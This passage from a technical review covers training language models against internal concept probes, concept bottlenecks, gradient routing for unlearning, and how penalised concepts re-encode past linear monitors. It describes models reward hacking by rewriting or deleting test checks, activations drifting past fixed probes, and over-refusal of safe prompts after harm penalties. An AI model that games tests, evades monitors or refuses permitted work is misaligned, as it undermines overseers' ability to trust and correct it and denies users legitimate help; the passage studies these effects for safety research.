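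Two methods lowered the reward for attempts with above-average shortcut scores. Passing the tests earned 3.5, and code that compiled but failed them earned 0.5. If an attempt scored one standard deviation above average, the additive method subtracted 2, leaving 1.5 for a successful cheat and −1.5 for a failed attempt. The multiplicative method instead multiplied the reward by about −0.46, giving −1.6 and −0.2, so it penalised successful cheating far more than failure.

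The multiplicative method reduced the rate of rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. The additive method left the rates at 64.8% and 47.8%. A penalty based on another language model's judgement of the output reduced them to 31.6% and 23.6%, so using the internal signal had only a moderate advantage over judging the output.

### Harmful answers

Sometimes training uses only the internal score, with no task reward. Libon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* on two chatbots that complied with harmful requests. One was a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. The other was an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B, meaning one with its refusal direction removed.

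The researchers trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The chatbot then wrote its own answers, and each token with probe score q added max(0, 1 + q) to the loss. For example, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the loss, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. A KL term limited changes to the chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions.

With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero but the chatbot's answers stayed harmful, because its activations moved past the probe's boundary. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers kept training the probe on the changed model. In the ICML 2026 version of this work, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, restarting the probe from scratch at every step also worked.

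The selected versions of the chatbots explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model responded that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The loss penalised harmful activations but did not specify what a good answer would be.

One advantage of the probe-trained models was their resistance to abliteration, which removes a model's refusal direction. Abliteration raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 chatbot from 0.09 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by no more than 0.07. Their harmlessness evidently did not depend on the refusal direction.

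Fel and colleagues used the same two chatbots but turned the score into a reward. They measured harm along a difference-of-means direction in a frozen copy of the original model, so training could improve the reward only by changing the text. On the requests used to choose the best version of each model, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for Libon and colleagues' method. The table shows results on prompts not used for that choice. A forced opening means the researchers began the chatbot's answer with words agreeing to the request.

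| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, forced opening | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 91% |
| Mistral | DPO | 0.38 | 0.62 | 91% |
| Mistral | Probe penalty | 0.21 | 0.22 | 91% |
| Mistral | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Llama 3 | None | 0.72 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Llama 3 | DPO | 0.52 | 0.42 | 90% |
| Llama 3 | Probe penalty | 0.30 | 0.26 | 86% |
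| Llama 3 | Reward from frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 81% |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers but made the chatbots refuse more safe requests. Fel and colleagues report a refusal rate of 14% to 20%, measured on the same safe prompts they used to select a version, under a rule that allowed up to 20%. On the unseen safe prompts in the table, Mistral failed to answer a third. These prompts come from XSTest, which is designed to catch excessive caution, so the rate on everyday requests may be lower. Each setting had only one run.

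The choice of direction mattered here too. Harmfulness after a forced opening was 0.02 to 0.04 with the difference of means in the frozen copy, but 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers replaced it with one of several probes.

Longer training made the answers worse without raising the harmfulness score. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the chatbots responded to harmful requests with long moralising speeches or strings of refusal phrases that ran until they hit the length limit. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama 58%. The frozen copy still gave such text low harm scores, and the reward did not favour short, useful replies. A developer using this method therefore cannot rely on the harm score to decide when to stop training.

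### Honesty and toxicity

Probe penalties gave cleaner results for honesty than for harmfulness. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with a penalty based on probes for dishonesty, and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest responses rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, any of which could flag a response as dishonest. The responses stayed coherent, and typically challenged a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed. The harmfulness penalty may have produced so much odd text because a harmful request has no obvious harmless answer, whereas an obvious alternative to lying is to state what the model already believes.

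In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways to use a probe on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In one, they used the probe to pick a more toxic and a less toxic response from five responses to each prompt, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. It fell to 11% when they used a text classifier to pick the pairs, but this comparison favours the classifier because they also used it to grade the final responses.

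In the other, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that the probe classified as toxic. Imitation alone raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this only to 35%. With 100 test prompts and one run, a difference of three prompts could easily be due to chance. The two parts of this loss also conflict, because the main loss rewards the model for predicting toxic words while the penalty favors activations that look harmless as the model processes them. In DPO, the probe only selects which text to prefer, so the model has to change what it writes.

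### What the method needs

The model must already represent the concept. Models usually do represent harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after fine-tuning on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them, although the models still represented harmfulness in a linearly readable form. An auxiliary objective can therefore still act on the concept in such models, even where behaviour no longer depends on it. A model trained on filtered data may lack the concept it needs. The models trained without medical text could barely distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a penalty that applied to only one of those subjects would have had little to act on.

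The developer also needs examples that differ in the concept and in little else. Their exact wording can matter. Fel and colleagues found that a sycophancy direction built from replies containing only an answer letter steered the model less well than one built from replies that also said "I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree".

A study of chest X-rays tested whether an AI system could find an unwanted concept by itself. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, but every training image of one also showed the drain that doctors use to treat it. A language model rated how likely each feature from a sparse autoencoder was to be a misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalties based on the language model's ratings matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases.

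Nobody told the language model which images contained drains, but the researchers built the penalised directions from 600 images they had balanced by disease and drain, which requires labels for both. The experiment shows that an AI system can help to name the concept, but people still supplied images in which that concept varied independently of the disease. The test groups were also small, with only 25 patients in each.

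Finally, the penalty has to act at a layer where the concept is present and still affects the output. When Fel and colleagues moved the penalties for the bird classifier from the last layer to the ninth block, worst-group accuracy fell to between 85.9% and 93.8%. A résumé screener might have a gender coordinate at layer 10 and pass on the applicant's first name in other coordinates. If layer 15 recomputes gender from the name, the score can still depend on gender even when the penalty on the layer 10 gender coordinate is zero.

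### Which rules fit

The résumé rule fits this method well in principle. The screener produces a single score, a language model almost certainly represents gender, and a developer can make contrast pairs by changing the name and pronouns on a résumé. Fel and colleagues use this rule as their example, although their experiments don't include a résumé screener. The choice of pairs also determines what the penalty acts on. The direction can miss any gender cue that the pairs leave out, and it will partly reflect experience if the paired résumés also differ in experience.

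The reliance penalty could also encode some rules that have exceptions. Fel and colleagues multiplied it by an indicator that is 1 when a second concept is present and 0 otherwise. They used this to make a classifier recognise a breed of dog by its tongue when the tongue was visible and by its ears when it was not. In a similar test with golf balls, on images that included a tee, hiding the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by only 7%. A developer might use the same method to let a medical model use a patient's sex for some diseases but not for others. So far, the evidence comes from readouts on a frozen image network, not from language models.

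Auxiliary objectives that act on internal concepts are poorly suited to rules that depend on exact quantities. A limit of one point in a hundred or a deadline of 72 hours is easy to write as a formula over outputs, but there is no reason to expect a network to have an internal direction that represents violating it. These objectives do not work for rules that depend on facts outside the input. If a chatbot may disclose a record only to someone with permission, and nothing in the conversation shows who has permission, the network's activations cannot contain that information.

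The rule against helping to build weapons is harder to classify. Models represent harm clearly, and the reward from a frozen copy made harmful answers rare. But the direction came from the average difference between harmful and safe answers on many subjects, and the loss of safe answers suggests that it also captured features that the two kinds of request share, such as alarming words. The developer would need pairs of answers on the same subject, only one of which gives usable help, to permit an explanation of how vaccines work but prohibit instructions for spreading a virus. Subject experts would have to write or check those pairs, and for weapons the harmful answers would be dangerous to produce.

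## Giving a concept a fixed place in the network

To penalize an internal concept, a developer first has to find the direction that represents it. In the sycophancy runs, Fel and colleagues recomputed this direction every ten steps because training can move it. A developer can instead decide before training where the network will store a concept, so that people can later read, overwrite or delete it without searching for it. How useful this is depends on whether the concept stays there and whether the network keeps another copy elsewhere.

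### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, forced a network's computation through a short list of named concepts. One part of the network, g, turns an input x into predicted concepts. A second part, f, receives only those predictions and produces the output, f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output is the severity of arthritis. Every training example needs labels for its concepts as well as its answer. The joint version of the method minimises

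Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)); yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ); cᵢⱼ)],

where L_Y is the error on the answer, L_C is the error on each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. In two other versions, g learns from the concept labels alone. The sequential version then trains f on g's predictions, and the independent version trains f on the true labels.

On the X-rays, the joint bottleneck graded severity slightly better than an ordinary network did. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes such as wing colour, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, modestly worse than an ordinary network (17.5%) but better than the other two bottlenecks (about 24%). The method made the representation more readable, with attribute predictions that were wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

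The bottleneck also lets people correct the network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value, and the predicted severity will change accordingly. Koh and colleagues point out that editing the concepts would not change the answer if the network predicted them as a side task, separately from the answer but from the same activations.

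For the résumé screener, the developer could list qualifications and years of experience as concepts and leave gender out. The rule about what the screener must ignore then becomes a list of what it may use. Gender could still affect the résumé's score through years of experience, but not through names or club memberships. This holds only if each concept score contains no information beyond its concept.

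### Leakage

Suppose the screener's only concept is "has relevant experience", and all the applicants in its training data have it. Half are men, whom the employer hired, and half are women, whom it rejected. If g scores the men 0.9 and the women 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 marks the concept as present for everyone, so g is 100% accurate. But f can compute 10 × (score − 0.8), which is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, and reproduce the biased decisions exactly, a problem researchers call leakage.

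The joint loss may do little to prevent the leak. With the usual logarithmic loss, the two scores give losses of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22, or 0.16 on average. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the bird task, which would make the leak add 0.0016 to the joint loss. Without the leak, f would have to guess the hiring decisions, giving a loss of ln 2 = 0.69.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a user replaces a woman's score of 0.8 with the true value of 1, f returns 2, which is higher than any man's result, although g had already classified her experience correctly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports both problems. The output relies on the leaked information instead of the concepts, so the concepts are misleading as explanations and editing them has less effect.

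The cause is that the concept loss does not stop a concept's internal number from carrying other information. As the critique *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it, the network assigns each concept its own number and converts it into a probability, and the loss trains the number only to predict the concept. The number may also not track the intended concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

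One remedy is to train g and f separately. This raised the error on birds by about four percentage points, though some of the joint version's advantage may have come from leakage. Another remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. In the example, rounding gives every applicant a 1, so f cannot distinguish men from women. Rounding fails if g makes different mistakes for different groups. If g misses experience more often on women's résumés, the rounded score still carries information about gender.

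Newer concept bottlenecks need less labelling, but they can still let through information beyond the concepts themselves. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes one design in which a language model proposes the concepts and a network that matches images to text scores how well each concept fits the image. The output depends on those continuous scores, which can carry the extra information.

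### Steerling-8B

A language model needs far more concepts than a model that grades arthritis. The company Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, and says that everything the model generates passes through explicit concepts that people can edit. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes two kinds of edit. A user can suppress the concepts active in a harmful answer, or record the pattern of concepts behind the reply "I cannot help with that" and impose it on another request.

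In what it calls an initial evaluation, Guide Labs tested these edits on harmful requests about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. It claims that the edits cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than it got by fine-tuning a Llama model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples. The comparison involves two different base models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. The company doesn't report how often the edited model refuses harmless requests, which matters because imposing a refusal would make it refuse those too.

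The unedited model answered 80% of the harmful requests even though the concepts were already in place, so giving them a place did not make the model obey a rule. Someone outside the model has to decide when to edit them. Guide Labs has left a fuller account of the architecture for later, and its results do not show whether the concepts leak.

The company also traces each output to the training documents closest to it in meaning. This may help when a model repeats a recipe for a smoke bomb, but it probably would not have found the source of OLMo 3's sycophancy, because the preference pairs that caused it did not look sycophantic.

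### Flags that a model learns to use

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tested whether a language model would rely on a fixed location for a concept when it was free to ignore that location. They used Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with 3,072 coordinates in each layer's activations. They reserved 16 coordinates as flags for five topics (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) and left the other 3,056 unrestricted. The model could therefore have set the flags correctly while still using its own representations of the topics.

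Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers inserted the correct flag values at every layer while the model learned to predict text. The flags showed which topics the coming answer would need, so using them made prediction easier. In the second stage, the researchers stopped inserting the values and minimised

L = L_text + λₜ · mean (h − ĥ)²,

where h is the model's own value in a reserved coordinate, ĥ is the correct value, and λₜ rises during training. The model therefore learned to use the flags before it had to produce them.

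The trained model set its flags reliably from the fifth layer on. When the researchers asked for a funny story and switched on the flags for animals and dogs, the model wrote about a dog. When they left the animal flag on but switched the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. The flags clearly influenced the output, though the evidence for control is examples like these rather than a measured success rate.

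The researchers also checked for copies of the topics outside the reserved coordinates. Before training, linear probes on all 3,072 coordinates of one layer detected the five topics with an average accuracy of 82.3%. After training, refitted probes on the 3,056 unreserved coordinates averaged 71.9%. Accuracy on finance, a topic without a flag, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%, so general damage from fine-tuning cannot explain most of the drop. Ye and Cui argue that training gradually erodes a second copy because it takes up capacity the model could use for something else.

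The erosion was far from complete, as probes outside the reserved coordinates still detected programming 93.2% of the time. The researchers could use the flags as a switch, but deleting them would not remove the topics from the network. Reserving more coordinates also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved coordinates and to 12.22 with 128.

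The first stage may explain why this worked better than warning tags. Ye and Cui's model learned to use the flags before it began to produce them, whereas a model could learn to predict warning tags without using them.

### Anchored colours

A looser method, selective regularisation, fixes the position of a few concepts and lets the network arrange the rest around them. The evidence comes from a toy network that compresses a colour into a short code and reconstructs it. Extra loss terms spread the codes over a sphere and pulled examples labelled "red" towards a chosen point. Related colours settled nearby without being assigned a position. Deleting the red direction turned red roughly grey and damaged other warm colours, but left colours at right angles to red intact. Fixing red's position therefore did not isolate it from its neighbours. Damage to orange is reasonable because orange contains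 red, but deleting a dangerous subject could also damage a legitimate one close to it.

The experimenters at first introduced the colours in stages, starting with six primary and secondary colours and adding other hues, then variations in brightness and saturation. This failed in about a quarter of runs, leaving the codes in a crumpled arrangement with the colours out of order. Apparently, the arrangement the network had learned for the first six colours didn't suit the rest. Training on all the colours from the start, with the extra terms applied only to selected examples, avoided the problem.

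Two of the loss terms also conflicted. One held the codes on the sphere, while the other pushed them apart in straight lines and so moved them off the sphere. The total loss climbed from about 1 to nearly 10,000. Measuring the separation between codes by angle removed the conflict. The experiments used inputs of three numbers, which are very different from a language model's, but they show that the order of the training data can ruin a planned layout. Ye and Cui's two stages instead changed who supplied the flags.

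### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

Gradient routing leaves the loss unchanged and controls which parts of the network each example can alter. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply gradients by a mask as they pass back through the network, where a value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. In one experiment, they let the gradients for predicting the word "California" reach only one coordinate of a language model's running total in the middle layers. After training, the vocabulary items closest to that coordinate also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

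Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which applies the masks directly to the weight gradients. They wanted to train a model on Wikipedia and then remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The table shows how they treated each kind of article.

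| Article | Change to ordinary training | Alters reserved weights | Alters other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Block updates to the other weights | Yes | No |
| Random 10% of the rest | Switch off the reserved weights while the model processes the text | No | Yes |
| Remaining 90% | None | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the model learns to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which deletes whatever they hold.

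The researchers expressed each result as the amount of computing an unfiltered model would need to match it. After deletion, their 254-million-parameter model predicted biology articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computing. On general subjects, the deletion was equivalent to losing only 5% of the computing. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent loss was 38%, compared with 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for one that also removed those three subjects. Gradient masking kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the broader filter did, and removed slightly more biology than either filter.

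The removal also withstood retraining about as well as filtering did. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, the same as the strictly filtered model, while the lightly filtered model needed 85 million. A model whose biology knowledge was removed with RMU, which corrupts activations after training, needed only 13 million. The masked model may have been resistant partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general performance, the later part of its recovery matched that of the lightly filtered model. They also expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering to facts supplied in the prompt.

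Masking changes the representation as well as the weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models, using masking in a share of the training steps that ranged from none to all, and did not delete the reserved weights. The more masking they used, the further apart the last layer's activations were for biology and other text. They then applied three standard methods for removing knowledge. With two of them, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general ability as the unmasked model when the same amount of biology knowledge was removed.

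The developer has to choose the location early. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the masking rule to a model that had already finished pretraining. After deletion, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The rule keeps new examples out of the other weights but doesn't remove what they already contain.

### How unlabelled examples reach the right weights

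Any classifier will miss some biology articles, and these can alter every weight. But Cloud and colleagues found that much of what a model learns from such examples ends up in the reserved part, an effect they call absorption.

Suppose a network answers a biology question by adding a contribution f from the reserved weights to a contribution r from the other weights, and the correct total is 1. Training on labelled articles has raised f to 0.9, while r is still 0, so an unlabelled article produces an error of only 0.1. If training divides the correction equally, f rises to 0.95 and r to 0.05, and deleting the reserved weights leaves 0.05. If the labelled articles had instead been filtered out of the training data, there would be no f. The same unlabelled article would then produce an error of 1, and with enough repetition r would rise to 1.

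This depends on the reserved weights being active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design that used its removable part only on labelled examples. That design failed to remove the target knowledge unless every example had a label. The toy network would fail in the same way if f were switched off.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. This is equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish reaching the remaining weights. The share was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Even without a mask,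 gradients from Spanish text mostly altered the reserved weights, which is consistent with absorption.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can train the model once and offer different users different combinations of modules. When only half the data had labels, removing modules from an 800-million-parameter model reduced its performance on the removed subjects to the level an unrestricted model reached after 60% of its training. Filtering the training data instead reduced performance only to the 85% level. With complete labels, the modules performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

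Roland and colleagues consider absorption a possible explanation that still needs direct testing. They also don't know whether later training, such as RLHF, would preserve the separation, and they warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap.

### Removing a habit

In the Spanish experiment, the missing labels were spread at random. A real monitor is more likely to miss the same kind of violation every time. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this case with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved number puzzles in code and returned the test for its own solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by deleting one of the test's checks, which the monitor missed.

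When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. They then tried routing the gradients, which left the reward alone and let flagged attempts alter only a removable set of added neurons. Because the monitor no longer affected the reward, training gave the model no incentive to evade it. With the added neurons in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted them, it almost never cheated. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, this model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers deleted the neurons from a model trained without routing, it still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

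This result does not show that undetected cheating was absorbed. The model rarely used the undetected method, perhaps because the detected one already earned the full reward. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. They add that deletion will fail if the two kinds of cheating rely on different features. They also warn that it can remove useful skills that training happened to place in the same neurons.

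Deletion had one effect that filtering lacked. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and then instructed it to cheat. The model trained with routing did not cheat on any of the 99 tasks, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. The researchers ran each method only once, and they point out that ignoring such an instruction is not always desirable.

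### From a switch to a rule

A developer can also give a rule its own part of the network. Seo, Arık and colleagues, in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (2021), used one encoder for the task, which produces a representation z_d, and another for the rule, which produces z_r. The network joins αz_r to (1 − α)z_d and computes its output from the result. The training loss uses the same α:

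αL_rule + ρ(1 − α)L_task,

where ρ puts the two losses on the same scale. Training draws α at random, mostly close to 0 or 1, and the user chooses its value afterwards.

In one test, the network predicted the motion of a double pendulum with friction, whose energy must never rise. The rule loss was max(0, E_next − E_now), where E is the pendulum's energy. Raising α, the strength of the rule, made more predictions obey it, but high values made the predictions less accurate. People first had to write the rule as a formula over the network's outputs, and the user can weaken it by lowering α. Seo and colleagues measured how often the outputs obeyed the rule but did not measure what the rule encoder represented.

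A bottleneck with rounded concepts comes closest to enforcing the résumé rule, because it limits what the score can depend on. But the part that predicts the concepts can still treat men and women differently.

The rule against helping to build weapons is harder to secure this way. Removing a weapons module would have the same limits as filtering. With a flag for harmful requests, the model would still need to learn to refuse whenever the flag was on. Ye and Cui's first stage suggests that developers could teach this by inserting the correct flag while training the model on refusals, then having the model produce the flag itself. Overwriting the flag would show whether refusal depended on it. Ye and Cui's flags covered only topics such as dogs and food, so it is not yet known whether a model would rely on a flag for harm in the same way.

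## How penalised concepts reappear during training

Training a language model to use reserved flags for its topics did not erase the model's other representations of those topics. A penalty on a concept direction can also fail to remove the concept, because it acts on only one direction at one layer. If the concept still helps with the task, gradient descent can rebuild it as training continues, in another part or form of the representation that the penalty doesn't reach. This return of a suppressed concept is re-encoding.

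### Why a deleted concept grows back

Fel and colleagues derive re-encoding for a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into activations Wx. A fixed projection P deletes the concept's direction from those activations, as an extremely strong penalty would, and a readout w computes the output:

ŷ = wᵀPWx.

Let x• be the value of the concept in the input, W• the column of W that multiplies it, and δ = ŷ − y the error on an example. If W• changes by a small vector d, the output changes by (Pw)ᵀd·x•. With a loss of ½δ², the average gradient for W• is therefore Pw·E[δx•], and gradient descent moves W• the opposite way:

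dW•/dt = −(Pw)·E[δx•].

The first factor, Pw, is the part of the readout that survives the projection. It is the direction the readout already uses for the permitted features. The second factor measures how much the remaining errors vary with the concept. Suppose the network had fitted the task before the projection, and each unit of the concept adds β to the correct output. Suppose also that the concept has variance 1 and is independent of the permitted features. Deleting the concept leaves an error of −βx•, so E[δx•] = −β. The column W• then grows at a rate of βPw, and the output's coefficient on the concept grows at a rate of β‖Pw‖².

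W• does not appear on the right-hand side, so the concept starts to regrow immediately, no matter how thoroughly the projection removed it. The old encoding along the deleted direction receives no gradient and does not change.

In the toy résumé screener, let qualifications and gender be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that gender is −1 or +1. The activation is (qualifications, gender), and the readout (2, 1) fits past hiring decisions exactly. Deleting the gender coordinate gives Pw = (2, 0), and the score no longer depends on gender. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next training step adds 0.1 × 1 × (2, 0) = (0.2, 0) to the gender column, which goes from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). The first coordinate is now qualifications plus 0.2 times gender, so each unit of gender adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the score. After a second step, each unit adds about 0.64, and this contribution continues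 to rise towards its original value of 1 with further training.

A developer who checks the deleted coordinate will find nothing wrong. If the developer finds the penalised concept's new direction, (1, 0), and deletes that too, qualifications will also be deleted, because the concept and qualifications now share a coordinate.

The outcome is a little better when permitted features predict the concept, because the network can recover some of its lost accuracy by relying more on those features. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version of this case, in which reliance on the concept recovers quickly at first and then slowly. If the concept has a correlation of 0.95 with the permitted features, a developer who stops training between the two phases removes about 98% of the extra loss, and the concept returns to 53% of its old weight. With no correlation, removing as much of the loss would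 return the concept to about 85% of its old weight. Training to convergence restores the concept's full weight in both cases. Even at a correlation of 1, where the permitted features could replace the concept entirely, the concept regains half of its old weight under the same equations.

In transformers and other networks whose layers add to a shared running total, the concept can return in more places. The gradient pushes every block before the projection towards rebuilding the concept, and blocks after the projection can write it back into the total.

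### Three outcomes

In the experiments, the original direction stopped detecting a penalised concept for three reasons. The simplest is that the concept moved to a new linear direction, as in the derivation. When Fel and colleagues penalised their bird classifier along a fixed background direction, the difference of means between land and water backgrounds turned away from that direction during training. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this movement, but with longer intervals the background could reappear between updates.

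OLMo 3's sycophancy direction also moved, but less. After the reliance penalty, the original direction detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.931, down from 0.981, while a refitted linear probe stayed at 1.0. The regrown part of the direction had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses. A regrown concept therefore doesn't always become as entangled with useful features as it does in the toy screener.

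Sometimes the layer instead loses much, but not all, of its information about the concept. The gradient-times-input penalty shrinks when the concept's activation shrinks, and at the last layer of the bird classifier, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged. The original direction's performance fell to near chance, and refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. In ResNet-50, an older image network, the background remained linearly readable throughout under the same penalty. Losing the information suits the résumé rule, but not a rule to refuse harmful requests, because the model must recognise harm to follow it.

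A concept can also survive in a form that linear probes cannot detect. LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes activations as little as possible while making the average activation the same with and without the concept. Fel and colleagues applied it at the ninth block of the bird classifier while the whole network kept training. At that block, the original background direction scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, close to chance. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

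LEACE equalises only the averages, and two groups with the same average can still differ in how their coordinates vary together. Suppose qualifications c and gender g are each −1 or +1, and a layer has coordinates a = c and b = c×g. Men (g = 1) have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But a×b equals g for every applicant, and so does

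½(|a + b| − |a − b|).

The next layer can compute this with four ReLU neurons, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). Gender is then a linear feature again, and the score can depend on it.

### When the developer keeps updating the deletion

A developer who finds that a concept has moved to a new direction will naturally delete that direction too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one ReLU block below the deletion and one above. They deleted the concept, trained for 6,000 more steps, and recomputed the deleted direction at regular intervals. The network could reach 80.6% accuracy with the concept and 65.2% without it.

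When the concept's direction was recomputed every 20 steps or less often, the concept became linearly decodable again between updates, and a linear probe could predict 90% to 93% of its variance. Deleting the new direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% achievable from the permitted features alone, because the concept had regrown along the direction that carried those features and the deletion removed both.

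When they recomputed it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could predict at most 1.4% of the concept's variance. A developer who relied on that probe would have thought the concept was gone. But a nonlinear probe could predict 99%, and accuracy stayed at 80% even after a fresh deletion. The network was using the concept as fully as before, through products like the one above.

The nonlinear code grows slowly because at first no later layer can use it, so strengthening it barely lowers the loss. Frequent updates keep resetting the linear code, which grows faster, and this gives the nonlinear code time to develop. The nonlinear code is present even before training. In an untrained network of this kind, a nonlinear probe could predict 94% to 95% of the concept's variance after a linear deletion. When the researchers removed the block above the deletion, leaving only a linear readout, the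 network could not use the code and its accuracy fell to chance.

The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is specific to that experiment, which used one random seed. In a second version with five seeds and slightly different baseline accuracies, updating every 20 steps let the concept return in linear form for the first few hundred steps and then in a nonlinear code, in every run. A developer therefore can't choose a safe interval from these numbers. A behavioural check is more useful. If accuracy after a fresh deletion is higher than the permitted features alone allow, the network is still using the concept, even if a linear probe doesn't detect it. In real tasks, however, nobody knows exactly how much accuracy the permitted features allow.

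The result also depends on which direction is deleted. Deleting the direction of a least-squares probe, instead of the direction along which the concept moves the activations, left the concept completely readable and accuracy unchanged, so the network had nothing to rebuild.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept "remains detectable" depends on how much of the detector a developer may change after training. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels.

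| Level | What the developer may change | What the monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The concept along its original direction |
| 2 | The linear probe's direction | The concept in any linear form at the same layer |
| 3 | The type of probe | A nonlinear code at the same layer |
| 4 | The layer | The concept elsewhere in the same model |
| 5 | The model | The concept in the input or output, as another model reads it |

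Under LEACE, the background failed at levels 1 and 2 but passed at levels 3 and 4. The sycophancy direction weakened at level 1 and passed at level 2. Success at level 5 provides no evidence about the trained model's representation, because a different model does the reading.

A company that built a probe before training and runs it on every conversation needs success at level 1. Success at level 2 means only that the company could build a replacement, if it has labelled examples and notices that the old probe has failed. Fel and colleagues add that there may be outcomes beyond their three. A concept could spread across several layers or words, or into products of more than two features, and each of these might need a different monitor.

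### Probes before and after training

The results for language models depend heavily on whether the gradient passes through the probe's score or the score is used only as a reward. The table compares the original probes with refitted ones.

| Training | Measure | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, gradient through the score | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
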